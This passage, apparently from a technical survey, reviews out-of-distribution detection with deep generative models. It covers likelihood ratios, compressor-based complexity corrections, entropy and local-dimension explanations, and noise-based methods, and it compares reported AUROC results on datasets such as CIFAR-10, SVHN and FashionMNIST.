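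The project had started with DNA, a string of four bases written A, C, G and T. Identifying bacteria from DNA fragments could help doctors diagnose infections such as sepsis. However, an estimated 60% to 80% of genomic sequences belong to bacteria not yet identified, so many of a classifier's inputs would come from unfamiliar bacteria. Ren and colleagues trained an LSTM, a neural network for sequences, to predict each base from those before it. Its log-likelihood barely separated known bacteria from new ones, with an AUROC of 0.626.

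The log-likelihood depended heavily on GC-content, the share of bases that are G or C. GC-content ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria and tends to be similar in related ones. A fragment from an unknown bacterium can therefore get a high likelihood from its GC-content, even if it has none of the patterns that distinguish the known bacteria.

GC-content is a background property of the whole sequence, whereas empty pixels occupy particular positions in an image. The method's derivation divides an input by position, so it fits the images better.

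### How the background cancels

Ren and colleagues assume that each value in an input belongs either to the background, x_B, or to the semantic part, x_S, and that the two parts are independent. The likelihood then factors:

p(x) = p(x_B) · p(x_S).

A threshold on p(x_S) alone would ignore the background, but the data do not come with labels for the two parts. The researchers therefore train a reference model p₀, which they call the background model, on copies of the training data in which they have replaced some values at random. The replacements should damage the semantic patterns but preserve general statistics. The score is the log of the likelihood ratio:

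log p(x) − log p₀(x) = [log p(x_B) − log p₀(x_B)] + [log p(x_S) − log p₀(x_S)].

The method also assumes that both models capture the background equally well, so that the first bracket is close to zero. It further assumes that the main model's distribution over the semantic part is more sharply peaked than the reference model's, because only the main model trained on intact patterns. The main model should then assign a clearly higher probability than the reference model to familiar objects, but not to unfamiliar ones. A low score therefore marks an input as abnormal.

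An autoregressive model's log-likelihood splits into background and semantic terms without the independence assumption, although each term still depends on all earlier values. The FashionMNIST results look as the derivation predicts, since the scores for digits cluster around zero and the scores for clothes are mostly positive.

The background cannot cancel exactly. Replacing 30% of pixels at random limits even a perfect reference model to a probability of about 0.70 for a black pixel, however empty its surroundings. The main model can give the same pixel a probability close to 1. Each such pixel then adds about 0.36 nats to the score, a bias towards emptier images that the semantic pixels have to outweigh.

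### Choosing how much to alter

The alteration rate μ is the probability that the researchers replace each value. If μ is too low, the reference model is nearly a copy of the main model, and the semantic part cancels along with the background. If μ is too high, the reference model learns too little about either part. Ren and colleagues also tried penalizing large weights, which has a similar effect to adding noise. The strength of this penalty is λ.

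They chose both settings by measuring the AUROC on a validation set of outliers, separate from the test outliers. The validation outliers were NotMNIST letters for FashionMNIST and greyscale versions of the dataset's own images for CIFAR-10. The best μ was usually 0.3 for FashionMNIST and 0.1 for CIFAR-10.

Without the weight penalty, raising μ from 0.1 to 0.3 increased the AUROC for clothes against letters from 0.358 to 0.795. Ren and colleagues also tested tuning without real outliers. They simulated outliers by altering 2% of the pixels in familiar images, which led them to choose μ = 0.1 and λ = 100. The ratio scored 0.958 against MNIST with these settings, and they concluded that the method is easy to tune.

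However, in their own validation results, the same settings gave an AUROC of only 0.414 on NotMNIST. A designer who relied on simulated outliers would have got a detector that worked well for digits but was worse than guessing for letters. These figures come from a single run, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but they are evidence against the claim that tuning is easy.

With the settings tuned on real outliers, the average AUROCs over ten runs were:

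| Training data | Unfamiliar data | Likelihood | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.089 | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.095 | 0.930 |
| Known bacteria | Newly discovered bacteria | 0.626 | 0.755 |

Most of the improvement comes from altering the data. Without the weight penalty, the ratio scored 0.973, 0.931 and 0.732. On SVHN, an ensemble of 20 classifiers scored slightly higher than the ratio, at 0.946, but it needed class labels. On DNA, the ratio scored well above every other method compared, including the same kind of ensemble, which scored 0.695.

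### A benchmark of newly discovered bacteria

Ren and colleagues built the DNA benchmark because pairs of image datasets do not reflect the conditions a deployed system would face. They downloaded 11,672 bacterial genomes and treated each genus, a group of closely related species, as a class. The familiar data come from ten genera known before 2011, including *Salmonella* and *Staphylococcus*. Sixty genera discovered between 2011 and 2016 serve as validation outliers, and sixty discovered later serve as test outliers.

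The familiar test sequences also come from genomes released after the start of 2016, which keeps them separate from the training genomes. The researchers cut all the genomes into fragments of 250 bases, a common length for sequencing machines, and drew 100,000 fragments per class.

Splitting by date makes the test more realistic, since a designer working in 2011 could not have collected examples of bacteria that nobody had found yet. The test is also harder than telling images of digits from images of clothes, because the new genera are scattered among the old ones on the bacterial family tree.

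The likelihood ratio was generally better at detecting genera more distantly related to the training data. Its AUROC had a correlation of 0.570 with the genetic distance to the nearest training genus. The AUROC was 0.904 for *Moorea*, a fairly distant genus, but only 0.535 for *Lelliottia*, one of the two closest. The ensemble of 20 classifiers did worse than the ratio on most genera, but it could still recognise some close relatives on which the ratio was weak, scoring 0.866 on *Lelliottia*.

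### General images as the reference

In *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks through Hierarchies of Distributions*, Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020) proposed a broader account of what a likelihood ratio should cancel. They argued that convolutional networks learn much the same low-level features from any collection of natural images, such as the tendency of neighbouring pixels to be similar, and that these features dominate the likelihood.

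Glow models trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and 80 Million Tiny Images ranked images by likelihood in nearly the same order, with a Spearman correlation above 0.96 between any two models. This was true even of the SVHN model, trained on house numbers, and the CIFAR-10 model, trained on animals and vehicles. Such similar rankings are hard to explain if the likelihood mainly reflects what each model has learned about its own training set.

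A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). The researchers also made hybrid images by combining the amplitudes of one image with the phases of another. The hybrids looked more like the image that supplied the phases, but their likelihoods correlated strongly with those of the image that supplied the amplitudes (above 0.8, compared with below 0.05 for the phases).

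Replacing Glow's convolutions with fully connected layers, which do not favour local patterns, raised its AUROC for FashionMNIST against MNIST from 0.15 to 0.81. Its likelihood on FashionMNIST was much worse, though, at 4.8 bits per dimension instead of 2.9.

Schirrmeister and colleagues therefore used a model of general images as the reference, trained on a million pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images. This avoids having to choose an alteration rate, and the same reference can serve many training sets. The table gives AUROCs for Glow with two possible references, both trained on the general images:

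| Training data | Unfamiliar images | Likelihood | Ratio to Glow | Ratio to PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.088 | 0.939 | 0.166 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN (scenes) | 0.693 | 0.892 | 0.168 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.517 | 0.668 | 0.534 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.492 | 0.528 | 0.542 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.983 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

With a matching reference, the ratio improved every result, though it remained weak on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. The cancellation can easily fail, as the last column shows. PixelCNN++ models the CIFAR photographs much better than Glow does, but its advantage on house numbers is smaller. Subtracting its log-likelihood therefore lowered the scores of familiar photographs more than those of house numbers. When both models were PixelCNN++, the AUROC against SVHN was 0.944. A better reference model can thus make detection worse, because the two models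 need to share biases.

The method can also work outside ordinary photographs. Schirrmeister and colleagues trained Glow on one type of MRI scan and tested it on three others. Likelihood alone scored 0.533, and the likelihood ratio against the model of general images scored 0.683. A reference model trained on all four types of scan raised the score to 0.783, but its training data included the kinds of scan it was supposed to help detect.

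The ratio does not remove the effect of all low-level features. Among 120,000 pictures from the web, those with the highest ratios under the CIFAR-10 model tended to be blue, though some did show birds and planes.

The general images can also serve as outliers during training. Schirrmeister and colleagues added an objective that pushes the main model's likelihood for these images below the reference model's. The AUROC for CIFAR-10 rose to 0.986 against SVHN and to 0.845 against CIFAR-100. A plain classifier they trained to distinguish CIFAR-10 from the general images scored 0.93 and 0.89, so the density models were better against SVHN but worse against CIFAR-100.

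They also found a method that needs no reference model. Glow processes an image at three successively coarser scales, and each scale contributes part of the log-likelihood. The last scale's contributions had an average correlation of only 0.26 between models trained on different datasets, compared with 0.99 for the full log-likelihoods. The last scale alone scored 0.929 against SVHN and 0.600 against CIFAR-100. The original model thus already contained most of the difference between photographs and house numbers, but the finer scales obscured it in the full log-likelihood.

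### Ratios within a single VAE

Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*, found that the ratio based on altered data is much less reliable for VAEs. It scored 0.924 for FashionMNIST against MNIST, but only 0.265 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. They suggest that a VAE smooths out background detail when it compresses an image into a small hidden code, which would weaken the pixel-by-pixel contrast between the two models.

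Their alternative, likelihood regret, compares a VAE with a version of itself adapted to the input:

regret(x) = bound on log p(x) with the encoder refitted to x − bound with the original encoder.

The refitting takes 100 training steps on the single image and leaves the decoder unchanged. If the image is familiar, the original encoder should already be close to the best one for it, so the bound should improve only a little. A large improvement marks the image as abnormal. In these experiments, the calculation took less than 0.3 seconds per image.

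Regret scored 0.988 for FashionMNIST against MNIST and 0.875 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. It scored lower for CIFAR-10 against the scenes in LSUN (0.691) and the faces in CelebA (0.714), whose textures resemble those of CIFAR-10. For a VAE trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, regret scored 0.924, while likelihood alone scored 0.982.

Regret measures how much of the encoder's error refitting the encoder removes, even though it looks like a likelihood ratio. Refitting brings the bound closer to the VAE's true log-likelihood without changing that likelihood. An image can therefore have both a high likelihood and high regret if the encoder describes it badly. When Xiao and colleagues refitted the decoder as well, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN fell to 0.195, because a complete VAE can easily overfit any single image, familiar or not.

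Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know*, compared different layers of one model. A hierarchical VAE has several layers of hidden variables. The lowest tends to encode fine detail, and the highest encodes more general features. Normally the encoder sets every layer. They calculated a second bound in which the encoder sets only the higher layers and the model draws the lowest k layers from its own prior, given the layers above. The model then fills in details that are typical of its training data. With celebrity faces, for example, an unusual pair of sunglasses first turned into ordinary glasses and then disappeared as k increased.

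The score is the ordinary bound minus this second bound. As with regret, the true log-likelihood cancels, leaving only the difference between the errors of the two approximations. A large score means that the higher layers alone describe the image poorly.

BIVA, a ten-layer hierarchical VAE trained on CIFAR-10, shows the effect clearly. With the ordinary bound, it assigned 2.35 bits per dimension to house numbers and 3.46 to CIFAR-10 photographs, so the unfamiliar images had the higher likelihood, as usual. When the model drew the lowest two layers from its prior, these values rose to 25.1 and 19.7. The likelihood of the house numbers therefore fell more, and the score had an AUROC of 0.891. A simpler hierarchical VAE had an AUROC of 0.811 on this pair, and another had 0.984 for FashionMNIST against MNIST.

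These results somewhat overstate how well the method would work in deployment, because Havtorn and colleagues chose the k that gave the best AUROC for each unfamiliar dataset, which a deployed system could not do. They suggest calculating the score for every k and flagging an input if any score is unusual, but this could increase false alarms.

### The guess behind every ratio

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, which also justifies Bishop's threshold, implies that the best score for detecting anomalies with density u is u(x)/p(x). A ratio to a reference model is therefore the best score if the anomalies follow the reference model's distribution. Bishop assumes that u is uniform. The method based on altered data instead assumes that anomalies look like noisy training data, and Schirrmeister and colleagues assume that they look like general images from the web. Bomatter and colleagues note that a correction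 based on file compressors can also be read as a likelihood ratio.

The method in *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) needs samples of anomalies to estimate the likelihood ratio. It uses an auxiliary set of outliers in their place, as a guess at what anomalies look like.

The same reasoning covers scores that have no reference model. Let s(x) be any score that is higher for more abnormal images. There are only finitely many digital images of a given size, so a designer could always define

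u(x) = p(x) · e^(s(x)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The ratio u(x)/p(x) then rises with s(x), which makes s the best possible test for anomalies drawn from this u. For likelihood regret, such anomalies are images that the encoder describes badly. Havtorn and colleagues criticise other ratios for building in prior knowledge about the anomalies and say that theirs makes no explicit assumptions about them. But they also acknowledge that their score assumes a difference in high-level features and would probably fail if the anomalies differed only in low-level statistics.

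The lemma does not explain why altered training data should help detect house numbers, which look nothing like noisy photographs. A classifier trained to separate intact images from altered ones estimates the same kind of ratio directly. Ren and colleagues tested one that scored 0.455 for FashionMNIST against MNIST and 0.508 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The comparison is imperfect because the classifier used lower alteration rates, but it suggests that the success of their ratio depends on how the two density models happen to behave on images unlike their training data.

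That behaviour can change with something as simple as brightness. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, trained VAEs on CIFAR-10 and tested likelihood ratios on CelebA's faces at different brightness levels:

| Alteration for the reference model | 0.2 × brightness | Normal | 1.8 × brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 0.010 | 0.333 | 0.870 |
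| Gaussian blur | 0.941 | 0.458 | 0.004 |

With random pixels, the ratio missed nearly all the dark faces and detected most of the bright ones. With blur, it did the reverse. A designer who tested only dark faces would therefore choose blur and get a detector that fails almost completely on bright ones. Two other kinds of blurring also failed at some brightness levels.

A ratio can also worsen results where plain likelihood already works. Schirrmeister and colleagues say that Ren and colleagues did not test this case. In the VAE experiments by Xiao and colleagues, likelihood alone scored 0.999 for FashionMNIST against SVHN, and the ratio based on altered data lowered this to 0.785. For a VAE trained on SVHN and tested on images of a single colour, the ratio lowered the score from 0.213 to 0.136.

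Choi and colleagues proposed a score that estimates how much the trained model's parameters would have to change if a new image joined the training set. The score needs neither altered data nor a second model. On CelebA, its AUROC stayed between 0.774 and 0.976 at every brightness level they tested.

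## Input complexity, entropy and local dimension

An ordinary image compressor can serve as the reference model in a likelihood ratio without any training. Researchers proposed this in 2019 after finding that models assign high likelihoods to images that compress well. Later papers explained the pattern through entropy, and then through the number of directions in which an image can vary. Detectors based on these ideas correct the ranking for images of house numbers, which otherwise get higher likelihoods than the familiar images, but they remain weak when the unfamiliar images are about as complex as the familiar ones.

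### Compressed size and likelihood

In *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) trained Glow and PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10 and measured the likelihood each model assigned to twelve image collections. Images of a single random colour had the highest average likelihood, followed by handwritten characters, clothing and house numbers. CIFAR-10 came next, ahead of faces and traffic signs, and random noise came last.

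They then varied complexity directly. They divided images of random noise into square blocks 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 pixels wide and replaced the values in each block with their average. Larger blocks leave fewer independent values, and at 32 pixels the whole image is one colour. The likelihood under Glow rose with each increase in block size.

Averaging also reduces the variance of the pixel values, so this experiment does not separate the effect of complexity from that of variance. The ranking of the collections separates them better. Each single-colour image takes its colour at random from the full range, and each noise image takes every pixel value at random from the same range. A given pixel therefore has the same variance in both collections, yet the single-colour images have the highest likelihoods and the noise images the lowest.

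To measure complexity, Serrà and colleagues wanted something like Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an image. No algorithm can compute that length, but a lossless compressor gives an upper bound. They compressed each image with PNG, JPEG2000 or FLIF and divided the compressed size in bits by the number of values in the image. Across all the collections, the correlation between this measure and log-likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96 for models trained on CIFAR-10, and between −0.75 and −0.78 for models trained on FashionMNIST. Including noise and single-colour images, which are extreme on both measures, probably strengthened the correlation.

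Serrà and colleagues suggest that compressed size could replace the likelihood with almost the same result. This holds for SVHN, where the AUROC was 0.077 for PNG size alone and 0.083 for Glow's likelihood. It holds less well for traffic signs (0.356 against 0.609) and faces (0.414 against 0.621), so Glow had evidently learned something about CIFAR-10 that a compressor does not capture.

*Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* reports that, in five kinds of flow, simplified CIFAR-10 images landed in denser parts of the latent space than the originals. The paper proposes a mechanism in which unfamiliarity moves an image away from the latent centre and simplicity moves it closer. For images of house numbers, the two effects would roughly cancel, leaving them near the same radius as ordinary photographs, so a test based on that radius would miss them. The experiments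 show only the effect of simplicity, and the paper assumes the effect of unfamiliarity.

*Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) confirmed that the bias also occurs in rectified flows, a kind of continuous flow more recent than the models of 2019.

### A compressor as the reference model

Serrà and colleagues correct for complexity by subtracting it:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x).

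L(x) is the compressed size, and both terms are in bits per dimension. A high score marks an image as abnormal.

This is a likelihood ratio because every lossless code implies a probability distribution. A compressor that stores an image in n bits implicitly assigns it probability 2⁻ⁿ, and for any code that can be decoded unambiguously, these probabilities add up to at most one. The compressor is therefore a density model p₀ for images in general, and S(x) is the base-2 logarithm of p₀(x)/p(x), divided by the number of values. A simple image takes few bits under both models, so its simplicity largely cancels. A familiar image should take fewer bits under the trained model than under the compressor, because the model was trained on similar images.

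With FLIF as the compressor, the AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10 were:

| Unfamiliar images | Glow, likelihood | Glow, S | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.010 | 1.000 | 0.013 | 1.000 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
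| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.564 | 0.618 | 0.506 | 0.514 |

The score corrected the inversion on SVHN but remained weak on CIFAR-100, where even 0.736 overstates its performance. Serrà and colleagues used the training images as the familiar set, so the AUROC also reflects any difference between images the model has trained on and new ones. CIFAR-10's own test images scored 0.618 under Glow, which is a fairer baseline for CIFAR-100 than 0.5. Under PixelCNN++, the score hardly distinguished CIFAR-100 from new CIFAR-10 images. Serrà and colleagues point out that the two datasets contain some of the same kinds of animals and vehicles, so CIFAR-100 is not entirely unfamiliar.

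They describe the score as parameter-free, but its performance can depend heavily on the compressor. For Glow trained on FashionMNIST and tested on MNIST, the AUROC was 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000.

They also report that larger models improve the score. With PNG, doubling the number of layers in Glow raised the AUROC on SVHN from 0.783 to 0.950. But their figures for the larger model are identical to their FLIF results on every dataset, and their comparison of compressors gives 0.787 for PNG, so most of the apparent improvement probably comes from the compressor.

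The score can also work when the unfamiliar images are more complex than the training data. For models trained on FashionMNIST, Serrà and colleagues report AUROCs of at least 0.998 against SVHN and CIFAR-10. They did not report results for models trained on SVHN, where plain likelihood already works well against CIFAR-10. For a flow trained on SVHN and tested against CIFAR-10, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, found that the correction lowered the AUROC from 0.987 to 0.771. *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* reports 0.081 for the same pair. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, got 0.527 with Glow but 0.991 with ResFlow, another type of flow. CIFAR-10 images are more complex than SVHN images, and subtracting their large file sizes makes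 them look less abnormal.

One alternative is to keep complexity as a separate variable. *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* fits a Gaussian mixture to the compressed sizes and latent log-densities of the training images, then flags images with unusual combinations of the two. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, this scored 0.915 on SVHN and 0.832 on CelebA, compared with 0.941 and 0.528 for the subtraction. The gain on CelebA may not be robust. The paper reports 0.999 on CelebA with ResFlow, but Kim and Yoon got 0.405 using the method with PNG instead of JPEG2000.

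### The entropy of the unfamiliar data

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain the role of complexity by applying the identity behind maximum-likelihood training to unfamiliar data. If these data have distribution Q and entropy H(Q), and the model has density p, then

average over Q of log p(x) = −H(Q) − KL(Q, model).

The same holds for the distribution P of the training data. Subtracting one equation from the other gives the likelihood gap between the two datasets:

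gap = [H(P) − H(Q)] − [KL(Q, model) − KL(P, model)].

A positive gap means the unfamiliar data score higher on average. This happens if their entropy is lower than the training data's by more than the extra KL divergence. Even a perfect model, for which KL(P, model) is zero, can therefore show the inversion.

Take a model that is a standard bell curve in 3,072 dimensions and fits its training data perfectly. Suppose the unfamiliar data follow a bell curve with the same centre but a variance of 0.8 in each dimension. The entropy of a bell curve with variance v in D dimensions is (D/2) · log(2πev), so the entropy term favours the unfamiliar data by

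−1,536 · log 0.8 ≈ 343 nats.

The KL divergence costs them

1,536 · (0.8 − 1 − log 0.8) ≈ 36 nats.

The net gain is about 307 nats, exactly what the variance formula gives, since that formula is exact in this case.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to show when a gap in average log-likelihood is large enough that most unfamiliar images score higher than familiar ones. If the difference in log-likelihood between a random unfamiliar input and a random familiar one has positive mean μ and standard deviation s, the unfamiliar input scores higher with probability at least 1 − s²/μ². In the example, s is about 50 nats, so this probability is at least 97% and the AUROC of a likelihood threshold would be below 0.03.

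Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem ran no experiments, partly because entropy is hard to estimate in high dimensions. But the Glow results from 2018 allow a rough estimate for real images. A model trained on SVHN used about 6,320 bits per house number, and a model trained on CIFAR-10 used 10,640 bits per photograph. If these figures are close to the entropies, the entropy term favours the house numbers by about 4,320 bits. The CIFAR-10 model used 7,340 bits per house number, so the KL divergence is about 1,020 bits. Subtracting this from the entropy term gives the measured gap of 3,300 bits.

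The small KL divergence still needs explaining. Low entropy explains why house numbers can get high likelihoods once the model gives them a reasonable share of probability, but not why the model gives them that share. CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers presumably have no images in common, so a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would give house numbers no probability, and the KL divergence would be infinite. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem acknowledge this and accept that poor model fit may be part of the cause.

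A likelihood ratio cancels the entropy term in the identity. For a reference model r, the average of log p(x) − log r(x) over the unfamiliar data is KL(Q, r) − KL(Q, model), which depends on how badly each model describes the data. This may be why the compressor score can fail for flows trained on SVHN. Standard compressors are inefficient on photographs, which makes KL(Q, r) large and the photographs seem less abnormal.

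In the bell-curve example, the gap grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, while its standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. With 20 dimensions instead of 3,072, the gap would be 2 nats and the standard deviation about 4, for an AUROC of roughly 0.3 instead of almost zero. Tables usually have few columns, and Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, found that the inversion was rare in 47 tabular datasets. A flow's plain likelihood had the highest average AUROC of the 14 detectors they compared, at 0.858. They attribute this to the lower number of dimensions and to weaker correlations between columns than between neighbouring pixels. However, they count an inversion only when most other detectors do clearly better than the flow, which excludes one dataset where the flow and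 many of the other detectors did worse than guessing.

### Thin regions of high density

Entropy describes a whole dataset, but a detector has to classify one image at a time. Kamkari and colleagues measure an image's simplicity by its local intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which the image can change while staying in the region where the model concentrates its density. This number is two for a point on a thin sheet and one for a point on a thread.

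They use a three-dimensional example to show how a region can have high density and still hold almost no probability. The model is a mixture of two bell curves that lie far apart. The first stands for familiar data and has nearly all the probability. It is a flat sheet, with standard deviation σ in two directions and a much smaller ε in the third. The second has only a tiny share δ of the probability and is shaped like a thread, with standard deviation σ in one direction and ε in the other two. The ratio of the thread's peak density to the sheet's is about

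δσ/ε.

The thread therefore has the higher density whenever ε is smaller than σδ. With σ = 1, δ = one millionth and ε = one billionth, the thread's peak density is a thousand times higher, but only one sample in a million comes from it.

Dividing a region's probability by its density gives a kind of volume. In the example, this volume is proportional to ε³ · (σ/ε)^d, where d is the local intrinsic dimension, so each lost dimension shrinks it by a factor of σ/ε. This also suggests why the inversion runs in only one direction. If unfamiliar images were more complex than the training data and still had high density, they would fill a large volume and hold a lot of probability. The model would then generate them, which does not happen.

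The geometry shows how a model can assign high density to images it rarely generates, but not why a model trained on photographs would do so for images of house numbers. To explain this, Kamkari and colleagues rely on earlier work showing that flows respond mainly to low-level features, which both kinds of image share.

The dimension estimate for a flow uses the function that turns latent points into images. The function's matrix of derivatives at a point shows how far the image moves for a small step in each latent direction. The estimate is the number of directions in which the ratio of image movement to step size is above a cut-off. The cut-off is chosen so that the average estimate for the training images matches a separate estimate from neighbouring images. For diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, the estimate uses a related count.

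Their detector has two thresholds. It rejects an image if the likelihood is low, as in Bishop's rule, and also if the likelihood is high but the local dimension is low. The AUROCs for flows were:

| Training data | Unfamiliar images | Likelihood | Dimension alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.936 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.951 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.014 | 0.987 |
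| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 1.000 | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.391 | not reported | 0.655 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.521 | not reported | 0.562 |

Diffusion models gave similar results, with the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN rising from 0.064 to 0.944.

In the first four rows, the combined result equals the better of the two single measures, which is dimension when the unfamiliar images are simpler and likelihood when they are more complex. Neither measure helps much with CIFAR-100, whose images are about as complex as the familiar ones.

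Kamkari and colleagues also calculate the AUROC in a way that favours the combination. For each false-alarm rate, they use the pair of thresholds that catches the most unfamiliar images, which a designer could not know in advance. Because they can also switch off the dimension threshold, the combined result can hardly be worse than likelihood alone. The result is therefore weak evidence that a detector with fixed thresholds would work in both directions.

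Local dimension is also related to the older measure of complexity. *Energy Matching* (2025) estimated local dimension with another kind of generative model and found that the estimates correlate with PNG file size.

Kamkari and colleagues also scored images generated by the flows themselves, and one result supports the idea that some regions have high density but little probability mass. The flow trained on CIFAR-10 almost always gave house numbers a higher likelihood than its own samples, with an AUROC of 0.014 for separating the two. But a flow trained on MNIST also gave clothing a higher likelihood than its own samples, with an AUROC of 0.007, even though it gave clothing a lower likelihood than real digits. Clothing is more complex than digits, so the geometric account does not obviously predict this. Kamkari and colleagues regard the low likelihood of generated samples as an open problem.

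### Adding noise to unfamiliar images

If low entropy raises the likelihood of unfamiliar images, adding noise to them should lower it. Kim and Yoon give a lower bound for the effect. When independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to D-dimensional data with entropy H, the new entropy is at least

(D/2) · log(e^(2H/D) + 2πeσ²).

They tested this by adding noise to SVHN images but not to CIFAR-10 images. The AUROC under Glow approached 1 once the noise's standard deviation exceeded about 0.01, or two to three grey levels. This agrees with Lu and colleagues' finding that faint noise reverses the ranking.

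A real detector has no labels showing which images are unfamiliar, so Kim and Yoon use a second network to set the amount of noise. They call the method semantic proportional entropy manipulation (SPEM). A ResNet-152, a classifier trained on ImageNet, first converts every training image into a list of features. For a new image, the method finds the highest cosine similarity λ between its features and those of any training image. It then adds noise with standard deviation 0.4 · (1 − λ), so images that resemble the training data get less noise. The score is the flow's likelihood for the noisy image.

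In a variant, the flow never receives the image at all. Its input is pure noise with standard deviation 0.1 · (1 − λ). The AUROCs with ResFlow were:

| Training data | Unfamiliar images | Plain likelihood | Image plus noise | Noise only | Similarity alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.026 | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.028 | 0.936 | 0.946 | 0.953 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.635 | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
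| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.880 | 0.921 | 0.944 | 0.945 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The noise-only result arises because the strength of the noise depends only on λ, and an image-sized sample of 3,072 random values is enough to estimate that strength to within about 1.3%. The flow gives stronger noise a lower likelihood, so its score closely tracks λ. Summing the squared noise values would give much the same ranking without a density model. The detection comes from the ImageNet classifier's features, and using the similarity directly is simpler and, in most of these tests, slightly better.

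Kim and Yoon say they do not claim to beat similarity alone. They interpret the results as evidence that a flow's likelihood depends mainly on entropy and not on semantic content. The noise-only test shows that a flow can rank inputs with no content, but it is weak evidence of how flows rank real images. Another of their experiments suggests that entropy is not the only factor. They scored pure noise of increasing strength, and flows trained on CelebA began to reject it at lower levels than flows trained on CIFAR-10, although Kim and Yoon describe the two datasets as having comparable entropy. They attribute the difference to the KL divergence, which their method does not control.

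To test whether the flow contributes anything, they replaced the similarities with random numbers that separated familiar from unfamiliar images only moderately (AUROC 0.759). For a flow trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, the likelihood of the noisy images then gave an AUROC of 0.816, so the flow did add information. But the likelihood without added noise had given 0.997 on the same pair, so with an unreliable similarity measure, adding noise hid most of what the flow could already detect.

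## Local pixel correlations and the architecture of flows

Low entropy does not explain why a model of photographs gives house numbers any appreciable share of its probability. In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) argue that the training objective has only a limited influence on which unfamiliar images score highly, and that a flow's inductive biases matter more. These biases are the assumptions in its architecture and training procedure that favour some solutions over others. Flows for images tend to predict pixels from nearby pixels, which works about as well on house numbers as on photographs.

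### Where the leftover probability goes

A density must integrate to one, so a model cannot raise the likelihood of every image. Taken to its limit, maximum likelihood would put all the probability on the training images and leave none even for new photographs of the same kind. Trained flows remain far from this limit, since they give training and test images similar likelihoods. They therefore assign probability to images outside the training set, and the objective hardly determines which ones.

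Kirichenko and colleagues prove a simple version of this claim. For any bounded density p, any finite set of unfamiliar images and any value c, however large, there is another density that equals p at every training image, and so has the same training likelihood, but is at least c at every unfamiliar image. This density equals p inside a ball around each training image, with the balls small enough that together they hold at most half of the probability. All the remaining probability is in tiny balls around the unfamiliar images.

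The proof does not fully support the thesis, because the new density is zero for almost any new photograph, and a test on held-out data would reveal this. The mixtures that Theis and colleagues described avoid this problem, because mixing a small share of a house-number density into a good density of photographs hardly lowers the likelihood of any photograph, old or new. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) makes a related point, that researchers choose between models by their likelihood on held-out familiar data, not unfamiliar data.

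Flows can rank the datasets correctly if they are trained to. Kirichenko and colleagues trained RealNVP flows to maximise the likelihood of one dataset and minimise that of another, down to a fixed floor. The flows clearly separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN, CIFAR-10 from CelebA and FashionMNIST from MNIST, whichever dataset in the pair was the familiar one. But the separation did not carry over to other datasets. A flow trained to give CelebA low likelihood still gave SVHN about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10, and a flow trained to give SVHN low likelihood did the same for CelebA.

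### Prediction inside a coupling layer

In a coupling layer, the unchanged part of the image determines a shift t and a log-scale s for each remaining value:

new value = (old value + t) · e^s.

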